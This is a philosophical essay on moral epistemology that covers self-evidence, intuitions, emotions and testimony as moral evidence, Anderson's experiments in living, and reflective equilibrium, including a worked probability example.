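An older tradition holds that we can know some moral principles by understanding them. In 1930, W. D. Ross listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, show gratitude, be just, benefit others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning that it always counts in favour of an act but that other duties can outweigh it. Ross thought these principles are self-evident, as mathematical axioms are, though perhaps only to people with a certain moral maturity. He did not think it self-evident which duty outweighs the other when two conflict. So on his view it is self-evident that harming the man on the footbridge counts against pushing him, but not that pushing him is wrong.

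On Robert Audi's standard modern definition, a self-evident proposition is a truth such that anyone who adequately understands it is thereby justified in believing it, and knows it if she believes it on the basis of that understanding. Self-evidence is therefore a property of propositions, whereas an intuition is a mental state. A claim can also be obvious without being self-evident. It is obvious that a heavy object will fall if you drop it, but nobody could learn this just by understanding the sentence. Bedke borrows a moral example from McGrath. It is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke, but someone who had never heard that smoking is harmful could understand this claim perfectly and have no justification for believing it. Some self-evident propositions, moreover, are not immediately obvious. Audi counts it as self-evident that a grandmother can give birth to her grandchild,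 although this may not seem true until one thinks of a woman carrying her daughter's embryo.

Stratton-Lake, in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, credits Audi with improving on earlier accounts by holding that adequate understanding of a self-evident proposition justifies belief in it without compelling that belief. Someone can therefore understand Ross's principle about promises without believing it, so the existence of dissenters doesn't show that the principle isn't self-evident.

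Audi's and Huemer's accounts differ over claims that seem true but are false. Mathematicians once found it obvious that for every property there is a set containing exactly the things that have it. Bertrand Russell then considered the property of not being a member of oneself. The set of all things with this property would be a member of itself if and only if it was not, so no such set can exist. By Huemer's principle, the mathematicians were justified in their belief until they learned of the problem. Self-evidence can't have justified it, because only truths are self-evident. Huemer's verdict seems more plausible, and Musschenga agrees with Bedke that it is a mistake to make truth a condition of having an intuition. But the two accounts are compatible, since understanding a self-evident claim might be part of what makes it seem true. Audi now recognises intuitive seemings alongside intuitive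 beliefs.

It is also unclear how understanding a moral principle could justify believing it. Understanding "a vixen is female" justifies believing it because the concept of a vixen includes being female. Ross's principles don't seem to work this way, but Audi suggests that they are more like the vixen example than they appear. On his view, the concept of a moral reason contains the avoidance of causing pain, so anyone who grasps it can come to see that the agony of being burned with a red-hot poker is a reason not to burn someone. Bedke objects that this implies too many people are conceptually confused. Someone who rejects one of Ross's duties after long thought may be mistaken, but his mistake is unlike that of someone who thinks some vixens are male.

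### The seeming or the claim

When someone appeals to her intuition about the surgeon, her evidence might be the psychological fact that killing the patient seems wrong to her, or it might be the moral claim that killing him is wrong. Harman draws a version of the same contrast when he distinguishes what the witness observes from the event of her observing it.

If her evidence is the psychological fact, she needs a reason to think that a fact about her mind bears on how surgeons should behave. Harman's challenge then applies in full, because her upbringing may explain her reaction without any appeal to moral facts. Other people's reactions seem to count for as much as hers, since they are facts of the same kind. If her evidence is the moral claim, she can argue as moral philosophers usually do. A theory that permits the killing conflicts with the claim that it is wrong, whatever anyone feels.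 But a critic can then ask what entitles her to the claim, and someone who disagrees could just as easily cite the opposite claim as evidence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the killing's seeming wrong to her justifies her in believing that it is wrong, and she can then use that claim as evidence for or against theories. She doesn't need a premise about her own psychology, just as someone who sees rain doesn't need a premise about her visual experience. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny that philosophers rely on intuitions even to this extent, because they think the real support for verdicts on famous cases comes from arguments. But a philosopher can give an argument for a verdict and also rely on its seeming true, so Thomson's discussion of rights in Footbridge doesn't show that they are right.

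The distinction helps with an objection from Peter Singer, a utilitarian who thinks that moral philosophers give common intuitions too much weight. In 2005 he wrote that a moral theory "might reject all of them, and still be superior" to theories that fit them better, because its purpose is to answer what we ought to do, not why we think as we do. Bedke, in *Moral Intuition*, replies that moral theories are meant to explain what people intuit, not why they intuit it. For example, a theory should explain why the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five when a doctor short of a drug may let one patient die to save five. Similarly, an astronomer tries to explain why a planet was in a certain place, and leaves it to psychologists to explain why she saw it there. This reply seems right, but Singer can still ask whether the verdicts are true, since an astronomer with a faulty telescope would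 be trying to explain movements that never happened.

### Sidgwick's four tests

Sidgwick proposed four conditions that a principle should meet before anyone treats it as self-evident with the highest certainty available:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It appears self-evident on careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other principles that one accepts as self-evident.
4. Other people do not deny it, or at least not those whose judgment one has no more reason to suspect than one's own.

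The second condition is puzzling, because if reflection could establish that a principle is self-evident, the other three conditions would be unnecessary. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, takes the condition to require only that the principle seem true in itself, and not because the thinker wants it to be true or has heard it many times.

The principle "You ought to keep your promises" does well on the second and fourth tests, since it continues to seem true when most people think it over, and almost everyone agrees with it. It does badly on the first. If circumstances have changed radically since you made a promise, and the person you made it to has died and so can't release you, common sense leaves it unclear whether you are still bound. The principle also seems to fail the third test. In an example of Ross's, a man on his way to meet a friend as promised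 comes across accident victims he can help only by breaking his promise. He ought to keep his promise, but he also ought to help. Sidgwick regards such a collision as "absolute proof that at least one of the formulæ needs qualification".

Suppose we add qualifications, so that you ought to keep your promises unless the other person has released you, or has died and the circumstances have changed radically, or breaking the promise would let you give strangers urgent help, and so on. This principle is more precise and conflicts with fewer other principles. But it no longer seems self-evident to anyone, and people will disagree about the exceptions. Sidgwick thinks that common-sense rules in general command agreement only while they are vague.

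Hurka calls this unfair, because Sidgwick did not clearly grasp the idea of a prima facie duty. The principle can be read to mean that having promised to do something is always a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it. On this reading, the man has a reason to meet his friend and a stronger reason to help the victims, and these don't contradict each other. According to Ross, the man should still feel some compunction about missing the appointment, and he may owe his friend something to make up for it. This would be hard to explain if the accident had cancelled the promise. Ross's version passes the third test and has a good claim to pass the second and fourth. It does less well on the first, since it doesn't settle the question about the dead friend or specify how much a promise weighs.

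Hurka then applies the four tests to Sidgwick's own axioms. One of these is that a rational person is bound to aim at the good of everyone and not just at some part of it. If this means only that the general good always counts in favour of an act, it is widely acceptable, but it doesn't support consequentialism, because a promise might outweigh the general good. The axiom does support consequentialism if it means that nothing else counts, but Ross and many others would reject that claim. Principles that claim rather little therefore seem more likely to pass the four tests.

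### When a case and a principle conflict

In Singer's best-known example, which Bedke's encyclopedia entry adapts, intuitions about cases conflict with a principle. It may seem permissible to keep $5 that would save a child on the other side of the world, but wrong to let a child drown in a park pond to avoid paying $5 to have one's shoes cleaned. It also seems that how far away a child is doesn't matter in itself. Some other difference between the two cases might reconcile these intuitions. If there isn't one, we must reject at least one of the three. Singer keeps the principle about distance and rejects the intuition that it is permissible to keep the $5.

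There are general reasons to favor principles over intuitions about cases. Sidgwick points out that concrete cases are complicated, and that personal interests and habitual sympathies can distort our judgment of them. Someone deciding whether to give away $5 has an interest in concluding that he may keep it, but he may have less at stake when he considers in the abstract whether distance matters morally. Principles also correct mistaken intuitions in physics. Butterfill's *Kagan on Moral Knowledge* describes experiments in which people consistently judged that a projectile leaving a spiral tube would keep moving in a spiral, an error that Newton's principles correct. Singer also argues that many verdicts on cases have discreditable origins in evolution and emotion, though this argument raises its own problems.

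Kagan asks why verdicts on cases should have any special authority. Moral philosophers treat them much as scientists treat observations, and will usually abandon a general theory rather than a firm verdict. But we know a good deal about how the eyes detect a table, and nobody has a comparable account of how a reaction to the surgeon case could detect wrongness.

Besides the lack of a moral sense organ, Kagan points to how people respond to trolley problems. They react easily and forcefully to situations they have never considered, and minor changes in the description can drastically alter their reactions. He thinks this should trouble even expressivists, since it isn't obvious why diverting a trolley should engage anyone's emotions so readily. Disagreement makes the analogy between moral intuition and observation look weaker still. Colour-blind people fail to see colours that everyone else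 sees, whereas in ethics each side reports "colours" that the other can't see. Everyone accepts that some moral intuitions are mistaken, but Kagan takes seriously the possibility that the mistakes are much more widespread.

One reply is that we can't demand an independent check on every source of belief. Robert Cummins wants philosophers to calibrate their intuitions before using them, as they would an instrument. But if every source must first be checked against another, the second needs checking too, and we could never start relying on any of them. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood optics. Kagan came closer to this position in 2023, when he wrote that observation and intuition both involve appearances that give tentative justification, and that a sceptic needs to show what is especially wrong with the moral ones. The comparison is still somewhat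 too favourable to intuition, because we can touch what we see, measure it and predict what we will see next, but we have hardly anything except other intuitions to check the verdict on the surgeon against.

Defenders of intuitions about cases can also reply that Kagan's question applies to principles, since nobody has explained how we detect that distance is morally irrelevant, either. Ross thought that people come to see the truth of general principles through particular cases, which suggests that someone who discards the cases may lose her grounds for the principles too. This last argument is weaker than it seems, because people can become more certain of a principle than of the cases they learned it from. A child may learn that 2 + 2 = 4 by counting apples, for example, and end up more certain of the sum than of any count.

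Some general principles outside ethics have seemed obvious but gone wrong. The principle about sets led to a contradiction. Another principle says that taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, but applying it often enough implies that a single grain is a heap. Both principles failed because they covered cases that nobody had in mind when accepting them. Moral principles could easily fail in the same way, and the surgeon looks like such a case for the principle that one should always save the greater number. Together with the spiral tube, these examples suggest that neither the generality nor the concreteness of a claim is a good guide to its truth.

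Huemer's own method gives neither cases nor principles automatic priority. He starts with whatever seems true and resolves conflicts in favour of whatever seems most obvious. He illustrates this with an argument for nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad. Its premises are that good and bad, if they existed, would necessarily motivate every rational being, and that nothing could do that. One can also argue in reverse that enjoyment is sometimes better than excruciating pain, so good and bad do exist and one of the nihilist's premises must be false. Both arguments are valid, so Huemer compares the plausibility of their premises, and he finds the claim about pain far more obvious than any abstract claim about motivation. A nihilist could reply that obviousness is a poor guide in ethics, but he would have to argue for this from premises that themselves seem true.

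In a 2008 paper, Huemer is more selective. He worries that culture, evolution, self-interest and strong emotion distort many ethical intuitions, and that people tend to overgeneralise when they consider abstract ones. He puts more trust in formal intuitions, for example that anything better than a second thing is also better than whatever that second thing surpasses. Formal intuitions do seem less exposed to bias, but they settle very little by themselves. For example, someone can accept this principle and still give either answer about Footbridge.

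## Emotion, perception and lived experience as evidence

Most of the intuitions philosophers collect are about situations that neither they nor their readers have been in. People also form moral beliefs by feeling guilty about something they did, watching one person humiliate another, or living under a law for years. Such experiences may be a further kind of evidence, or just a more vivid way of having intuitions and learning facts.

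### Emotions as perceptions of value

Suppose Ana repeats a friend's secret at a party and feels guilty on the way home. She hasn't consulted a rule about secrets; what she did just feels wrong. According to *perceptual theories* of emotion, her guilt presents her act as wrong in roughly the way sight presents a table as red. Indignation would present someone else's act as an injustice, and compassion would present a person's suffering as bad. Christine Tappolet takes the comparison literally. Kurth, Crosby and Basse report her view in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* that being disgusted by maggot-infested meat means perceiving it as disgusting.

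Mitchell defends the comparison between emotion and perception in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*. Someone may stay afraid of a spider that she knows to be harmless, just as a straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows better. This suggests that emotions, like perceptions, are not beliefs. Perceptions also justify beliefs without inference, and on the perceptual view, emotions do too. Ana's guilt is then a reason for her to believe that she acted wrongly, though most perceptual theorists add that further information can defeat it. If her friend had announced the news to everyone that morning, Ana would no longer have much reason to think she did wrong.

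The absence of an emotion seems to be much weaker evidence. John Newton, a deeply religious man, had no moral scruples about his part in the slave trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*.

### Brady's objection

Michael Brady thinks the perceptual view gets the role of emotions wrong. *Emotional Insight*, Monteleone's review of the 2013 book of the same name, describes Brady's alternative. An emotion begins with a fast, rough appraisal and then holds the person's attention, which prompts her to check whether the appraisal was right. A man frightened by a lion keeps looking at it and notices its claws and teeth, which are his reasons for believing it is dangerous. Once he has these reasons, his fear adds no justification, so Brady concludes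 that it was only a stand-in for evidence.

He doesn't think this makes emotions useless. Ana's guilt might keep her thinking about the party until she remembers that the person she told was her friend's boss, and she would then understand why she did wrong. Seeing a table, by contrast, doesn't usually lead anyone to look for reasons to believe it is there.

The lion example doesn't quite establish Brady's conclusion. A smoke alarm is evidence of a fire before you see the fire, even though it gives you little further reason to believe in the fire afterward. Similarly, the man's fear is evidence of danger if he is more likely to be afraid when there is danger than when there isn't.

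Brady also argues, Mitchell reports, that fear can't be evidence of danger at all. On one theory of evaluative concepts, to judge that a dog is dangerous is partly to judge that fear of it is appropriate. If fear were evidence of danger, it would therefore be evidence that fear is appropriate, and Brady doubts that an emotion can justify itself. Mitchell answers that emotional experience can involve an awareness of its own appropriateness. For fear, a simpler answer may be enough. Someone whose fear of dogs has nearly always picked out the ones that bite has good reason to take it seriously next time. This answer is harder to give for guilt, because a woman whose parents taught her to feel guilty about dancing on Sundays has no event like a bite to check her guilt against.

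Brady also argues that we don't normally ask someone why she sees an oak as a tree, but it always makes sense to ask why she is afraid of a dog. He takes this to show that an emotion is never a conclusive reason for belief. Mitchell replies that asking a mourner at a funeral "Why are you sad that she died?" would be out of place, not only because it is rude but because the mourner's grief already strikes us as justified. He admits that most emotions do invite the question, and attributes this to the many ways they can go wrong. For example, fear presents something as dangerous *for me*, so my concern for myself can distort it.

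One could object that we accept the mourner's grief only because we know independently that a relative's death is bad. Mitchell responds that the death is a loss for the mourner in particular, and that her grief is part of what makes it one. This is plausible for grief but not for guilt. We wouldn't ask a father why he feels guilty about beating his son, but the beating would have been just as wrong if he had felt nothing.

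Brady's own account has trouble with people who search for reasons in bad faith. Monteleone describes a dangerous driver who gets angry when someone honks at him. His anger focuses his attention on the other driver's faults, because he wants to shift the blame. Monteleone thinks that emotions lead to understanding only in people who already want to understand. In *Affective justification*, Harrison (2021) also makes justification depend on the person, arguing that emotions justify beliefs when they come from learned emotional competence. Harrison thinks reliability isn't enough, since a clairvoyant's hunches might always be right even if the clairvoyant had no reason to trust them. But deciding who has learned to feel guilty about the right things itself requires moral judgment.

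### Seeing that an act is cruel

Harman's witness would say she saw that burning the cat was wrong. On one account, she sees the flames and the laughing faces and then makes a judgment, perhaps too quickly to notice. On the other, her upbringing has changed what she sees, much as training lets a radiologist see a tumour in an X-ray where a novice sees grey smudges.

We seem to see that people are angry even though anger has no shape or colour, so it is a weak objection to moral perception that wrongness doesn't look like anything. A better objection is that a cruel act and a kind one can look exactly the same. If a man is holding down a screaming child and pulling on her arm, this looks cruel to a passer-by who believes he is attacking her, but not to one who knows that he is putting a dislocated shoulder back in place. Defenders of moral perception can accept that beliefs make this difference,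 since a radiologist's knowledge also affects what she sees, but they then can't claim that moral perception is independent of the observer's other beliefs.

"Cruel" is also what philosophers call a *thick* term, one that both describes and evaluates. To call an act cruel is roughly to say that someone hurts another for pleasure or without caring, and to condemn it. The witness may well see that someone is hurting another for pleasure. If that is all she sees, perception gives her evidence for a derived moral claim, and she still needs the principle that hurting for pleasure is wrong.

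Whether a witness sees the cruelty of an act or judges it very quickly makes little difference to how far we should trust her. Either way, her verdict depends on her moral training, which might have been bad. A slaveholder could see insolence in a slave who looked him in the eye as immediately as the witness sees cruelty.

### Chappell on ethical experience

Moral philosophers usually accept thought experiments, simplified models and surveys as evidence. Sophie Grace Chappell, in *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, argues that envy of science has led them to leave out two other kinds, epiphanies and stories, especially first-person stories. She says they imagine that scientists collect data points and fit a theory to them, and try to do the same. She thinks this is a poor description even of science, much of which consists of measuring or inventing things. She also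 wants ethicists to use more evidence about harm and benefit. She thinks they avoid it for fear of sounding like consequentialists, although Aristotle and Kant both used it.

Chappell describes an epiphany as an experience in which a value strikes or even overwhelms someone, as beauty can. In a comment on her post, Thomas Hurka asks how this differs from having an intuition. The only difference he sees counts against her, because people who talk about intuitions usually admit that intuitions can be mistaken, but saying that someone was "presented with" a value implies that the value was really there. Crowds have been overwhelmed by the apparent greatness of terrible causes. Still, epiphanies about real events may have one advantage over intuitions about invented ones. The author of a thought experiment chooses its details, whereas a real event can involve a consideration that no author had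 thought of.

The case for first-person stories is stronger. Chappell holds that, other things being equal, what slaves said about American slavery is overriding evidence. If an owner claims that branding slaves or selling their children did them no real harm, and so wasn't wrong, the slaves are uniquely placed to contradict him. Their testimony changes how confident we should be in a factual premise, as the experiment on lobster nerves would.

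Chappell makes a similar argument about public debates over transgender people, who she says have no effective voice in them. One commenter asks what should happen when claims of harm compete, as in the dispute over trans women in women's sports. More generally, first-person testimony can show what a practice does to the person who testifies, but someone still has to weigh this against what the alternatives do to others.

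### Whose experience counts

Jaggar and Tobin (2024), in *Can Intuitions Justify Moral Claims?*, argue that philosophers' usual ways of deciding which intuitions to trust go wrong in unjust societies. Philosophers trust intuitions that seem self-evident, that fit with intuitions about analogous cases, or that come from people with philosophical training. Jaggar and Tobin think that each method relies on an assumption that is reasonable where everyone gets a fair hearing but systematically misleading where some groups don't. For intuitions that pass as self-evident or as common sense, the argument runs roughly as follows:

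1. What people find morally obvious depends partly on what they have lived through.
2. In an unjust society, the people harmed by a practice have less chance to speak and be believed than the people who benefit from it.
3. So what passes for moral common sense leaves out much of what the harmed people know.
4. So common sense is a misleading guide to whether the practice is just, unless people correct for the omission.

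They support the first premise with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's observation that white abolitionists could recognise the physical cruelty of slavery, but black abolitionists were needed to show how it deprived slaves of autonomy, dignity, honour and respect. They also cite Susan Brison's complaint that male philosophers, relying on their own intuitions, pictured rape as "normal sexual activity minus consent", which survivors find false and insulting. For the second premise, they point out that health-care providers routinely discount women's reports of pain.

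They add that privileged people tend to be more confident of their own sense of right and wrong. This is a problem for Huemer's method of resolving conflicts in favour of whatever seems most obvious. A slaveholder's right to his property may have seemed as obvious to him as anything else in ethics.

Jaggar and Tobin conclude that everyone affected by a moral claim may have something to contribute, and that people sometimes deserve extra credence on questions where their social position gives them an advantage. This is narrower than saying the oppressed are right about morality. A former slave knows what it is like to be someone's property, but this gives her no special authority on, say, the ethics of inheritance. Jaggar and Tobin call intuitions indispensable to moral reasoning, and say the intuitions of less powerful people can be a first clue that something is unjust. But they also say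 intuitions become reliable evidence only after people have assessed and refined them democratically. That seems too strong if it means intuitions have no weight until then. A slave's conviction that her owner was wronging her was surely some evidence, even if she never told anyone.

Testimony from people who don't complain is hard to interpret. Chappell makes an exception for slaves who were too broken in spirit to speak, or who had come to side with their owners. There can be a good reason to give complaints more weight than expressions of contentment, though not to count every complaint and ignore every expression of contentment. Suppose a visitor asks a slave, within earshot of his owner, whether he is content, and complaining would get the slave whipped. Say he would answer "yes" with probability 0.99 if content and 0.90 if miserable. A "yes" is then almost no evidence of contentment,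 but a "no" is ten times as likely from a miserable man (0.10 against 0.01). By the same reasoning, complaints would be weak evidence if the visitor were paying for them.

### Experiments in living

Anderson thinks people can also test moral beliefs by acting on them, an idea she takes from John Dewey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey regarded value judgments as tools for guiding conduct when habits fail. He thought we test these judgments by acting on them and seeing whether the results are satisfactory.

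In *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson describes intuitions about imagined cases as the product of "simulated deliberation". People often regret important decisions even after deliberating carefully, and she expects them to do even worse with cases they don't regard as real possibilities. One of her examples is the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, who thought that slavery violated the slaves' rights but proposed to free them over several decades, to keep the economy from collapsing and their owners from losing their fortunes. He wanted women's rights granted immediately.

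Anderson treats the abolition of slavery as a case in which practice corrected moral beliefs. Defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers were not moving south to become slaves.

Emancipation tested a further prediction, that freed slaves would work only as much as they needed to survive. Fuerstein's *Democratic Experiments*, drawing on Anderson's work on British abolition, reports that economic incentives were enough to keep people working. The prediction rested largely on the belief that black people were naturally lazy and wanted nothing beyond subsistence, so its failure undermined a common excuse for treating them as lesser people. The economic inferiority of slavery doesn't by itself entail that it was morally inferior.

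The freed people also helped define the experiment by contesting the terms on which they would work. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, they ended up with more freedom than they would have had under the a priori moral arguments of many white abolitionists.

This history doesn't show how much of the change in moral opinion was due to what people learned. Growing industries may also have given power to groups that had little to gain from slavery and could condemn it with little loss to themselves, whatever happened on the plantations.

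### Judging how an experiment turned out

Experiments help settle scientific disputes because people with rival theories can often agree on the result. Experiments in living can help settle moral disputes in the same way only if people can judge how a practice turned out without assuming the morality being tested.

Sugar production meets this condition, since anyone can weigh sugar. But it doesn't test the moral claim, because slavery would still have been wrong if production had halved after emancipation.

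Anderson's own test of principles is whether their results satisfy everyone who lives under them. Slavery failed because slaves hated it, and emancipation failed because many slaveholders hated it. She also counts organised mass refusal as strong evidence that a practice isn't acceptable. But the US Supreme Court's 1954 order to desegregate schools met massive opposition, which Fuerstein notes diminished only over many years. By the same test, this opposition would have been evidence against desegregation.

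Anderson can reply that we should discount the objections of powerful people who are defending their privileges. She could add that the opposition faded as people experienced desegregated schools, which seems better evidence than their initial reaction. But people also get used to bad arrangements, and deciding whether they have learned something or merely given up is partly a moral judgment.

Another commenter on Chappell's post contrasts ethics with medicine. A doctor who took a plague vaccine back to the 1300s would soon convince people that it worked, whereas moral reality doesn't seem to compel agreement in this way. The contrast is real, but calling the vaccine a success also assumes that it is better to survive the plague than to die of it, a value the doctor can ignore because nobody disputes it.

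Disputes about slavery were sometimes like this. Those who claimed that slaves were happier than wage workers had accepted the slaves' happiness as a standard, so the escapes were evidence against them. But Anderson's test assumes that right principles are those everyone could accept, including slaves. A slaveholder who said openly that it didn't matter what slaves could accept would reject the test, and the escapes would give him no reason to change his mind.

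## Reflective equilibrium: adjusting judgments and principles to each other

Intuitions, emotions and other people's experience sometimes conflict when they are counted as evidence. Most moral philosophers respond by adjusting their principles to fit their judgments about cases, and some of those judgments to fit their principles, until they all agree. This state is called *reflective equilibrium*, and so, often, is the method of reaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. According to *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, the name can also refer to a theory about when beliefs are justified. Most of the objections are to this theory, since someone could use the method to make her opinions coherent without claiming that coherence justifies them.

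### The steps and their history

The method goes as follows:

1. Collect your moral judgments, both about cases and about general matters, and set aside any you made while upset, badly informed or personally interested in the outcome.
2. Propose principles that would account for the judgments that remain.
3. Look for conflicts between the principles and the judgments.
4. In each conflict, revise whichever side is less credible.
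5. Test the revised set on further cases, and repeat.

Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes someone who is considering the principle that it is always wrong to lie, but judges that a certain lie would not be wrong. Suppose the lie would hide a refugee from people who want to kill him. She can decide that the lie would be wrong after all, or she can change the principle to "It is wrong to lie except to save a life." If she changes the principle, she then has to ask whether it would be wrong to lie to save someone from blindness, and she may have to change the principle again.

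Nelson Goodman described this kind of adjustment in the 1950s, though his subject was induction, or reasoning from what we have observed to what we haven't. Suppose we adopt the rule that each instance of a generalisation supports it. The rule works for copper, since finding that one piece conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. But it also implies that finding one man in a room who is a third son supports the claim that every man in the room is a third son. Nobody accepts that inference, so we amend the rule. In other cases we keep the rule and give up the inference, as a gambler should when he feels that a run of losses has made a win more likely. Goodman thought that such "mutual adjustments" justify rules of inference (quoted in Rettig 2017, *Reflective Equilibrium*).

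John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and gave it its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from convictions such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and looked for principles of justice that would fit them. He called these convictions "provisional fixed points", because even they could change. He also asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know what place they would have in society. If those principles clashed with a firm conviction, one could revise either the conviction or the description of the imagined choice.

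Rawls distinguished two forms of the method, and Norman Daniels developed the distinction in 1979. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds the principles that best fit her existing judgments and changes only a few judgments that don't fit. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, for example about what a person is or what morality is for. Someone who condemns pushing in Footbridge and approves of switching could reach a narrow equilibrium by adopting the principle of double effect. To reach a wide one, she would also have to consider the utilitarian's case against that principle and ask why the difference between means and side effects should matter. Rawls admitted that nobody could consider every principle and argument, and he compared his own theory with only a few others.

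Daniels adds a condition to prevent double counting. Suppose our thinker supports her principle with the theory that people own their bodies, but accepts the theory only because it explains why pushing is wrong. The theory then gives the principle no support beyond what the verdict on Footbridge already gave it. A background theory adds support only if there are other grounds for accepting it, such as what it implies about consent to surgery.

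### An example with weights

Suppose someone considers two claims separately. She gives the principle "Always save the greater number" a credibility of 0.8, and the verdict that pushing the man is wrong a credibility of 0.9. She then notices that the principle requires her to push him, so the two claims can't both be true. She gives up the principle because it is less credible. Later she learns that her reaction to the case depends heavily on the thought of touching the man. If this lowers the verdict's credibility to 0.6, the principle is now more credible, and she should readopt it and give up the verdict.

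If we treat the two credibilities as independent probabilities, we can work out how confident she should be once she sees the conflict. With the original figures, the chance that only the principle is true is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, the chance that only the verdict is true is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that neither is true is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The principle and the verdict can't both be true, so we divide each of these figures by their total, 0.28. The same calculation with 0.6 gives the second row.

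| Initial credibility of the verdict | Only the principle is true | Only the verdict is true | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 23% | 15% |

Even the more credible claim ends up well below its initial credibility, so someone who keeps it should believe it less firmly than before.

Comparing claims in pairs can also mislead. The principle conflicts with both the Footbridge verdict and the verdict that Harman's surgeon must not kill the healthy man. Suppose she gives this second verdict a credibility of 0.95, and the claims are again treated as independent. Even with the Footbridge verdict's credibility lowered to 0.6, the probability of the principle is then only about 7%, because it requires both verdicts to be false. The probability of the Footbridge verdict recovers to 56%, because the principle, its main rival, is now improbable. If the thought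 of physical violence distorts both verdicts, they are not independent, and the principle is more probable than this calculation implies. Daniels's earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes the best equilibrium as the one whose judgments, principles and theories together are most credible to us.

In each version of the example, the starting weights determine the result. Two people who follow the same steps will give opposite answers about Footbridge if one starts with the verdict at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. The method is a way to combine weights, which must come from another source, such as Huemer's principle that what seems true has some initial justification.

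### Brandt and coherent fictions

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a moral claim is more credible when a person initially believes it more strongly. Removing the inconsistencies from a set of moral beliefs doesn't seem to make them true, just as removing the inconsistencies from a novel doesn't make its events more likely to have happened.

One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from T. M. Scanlon, is that this objection neglects how people reach equilibrium. Someone in wide equilibrium has looked for counterexamples, heard the arguments for rival views and changed her mind where they persuaded her, so her view is usually more credible than that of someone who has done none of this. That seems right, but the comparison assumes that both people's starting points have some credibility. If two witnesses to a robbery are both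 guessing, we learn nothing from their agreement, however carefully they have checked their stories against each other.

Daniels conceded that it would be good to have an account of why considered judgments are reliable. Cloos (2009), in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, complains that Daniels and other defenders of the method avoided Brandt's question. Cloos wants to answer it by treating some moral intuitions as credible, though fallible, apart from their coherence with other beliefs. Baumberger and Brun (2021), in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, likewise require that enough of the beliefs in equilibrium have some credibility of their own. This is the right sort of answer to Brandt, but it makes the method depend on an independent case for trusting intuitions, which is what Brandt was asking for.

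Rawls wrote that the method is, "if you wish, a kind of psychology", and need not assume that objective moral truths exist. If the aim is to describe someone's sense of justice, her confident judgments are obviously relevant data. McPherson (2015), in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium*, considers this aim less interesting and argues that it leaves unexplained how, or whether, moral knowledge is possible. A constructivist could reply that reflective equilibrium is the procedure that determines which moral claims are correct, but would have to explain why it does.

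### Different people, different equilibria

Since people start with different judgments, they may finish with different principles, even if they all follow the method perfectly. If being in equilibrium justifies a view, then conflicting views are all justified, and justification looks relative to the person. A single person might also be able to reach several equilibria, and Rawls accepted that the course of her reflection could affect which one she reaches.

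Scanlon denies that we have to regard everyone in equilibrium as justified. We can find out where another person's reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision at that point. In the example with weights, the two people diverge at once, because one of them trusts the Footbridge verdict more. They can discuss whether the thought of touching the man distorts their reactions. If we can't fault either person, Scanlon thinks we may judge both views equally justified, and that this judgment is as objective as judging one more justified than the other. It also isn't unusual for two people with different evidence to be justified in conflicting beliefs. For example, two detectives who have interviewed different witnesses may reasonably suspect different people.

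The detectives can share their notes, though, which should usually bring their conclusions closer together. The hard case for Scanlon is when two people have heard all the same arguments and still weigh them differently. He can say that each is justified, but if there is a fact of the matter, at least one of them is wrong. Neither can cite having reached equilibrium as a reason to think the other is the one who is wrong.

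The order of reflection is easier to deal with. Someone who discards "Always save the greater number" and forgets about it will end up with a different view from someone who first considers it after learning why she reacts as she does. The difference should disappear if the first person reconsiders discarded principles whenever her evidence changes, though this is tedious and people may not do it.

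Some philosophers use other people's judgments so that their conclusions depend less on one person's starting points. In a study of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. Alice Baderin recommends using the public's verdicts on particular cases but not the public's theories. She thinks philosophers' own verdicts are unlikely to be independent of the principles those verdicts are supposed to test.

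### Conservatism

Another objection is that a method starting from existing moral beliefs will tend to preserve them. Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that all our judgments about particular cases may come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped groups survive. If so, fitting principles to these judgments would make old prejudices look respectable.

Defenders usually reply that the complaint applies only to the narrow version. Rettig reports that Daniels holds every type of considered judgment open to revision in wide equilibrium, and thinks background theories can force drastic changes. Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons most of her earlier morality. Baumberger and Brun describe a balance between a conservative pull from the beliefs someone starts with and a progressive pull from the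 aims of inquiry.

The method allows radical change, but an argument can change a person's view only if she finds some of its premises credible. A man whose every belief about women comes from the same patriarchal tradition may accept none of the premises in the arguments for equality. He probably needs new experience or someone else's testimony. The method can take account of these once he has them, but it doesn't require him to look for them unless that counts as part of considering all the relevant arguments.

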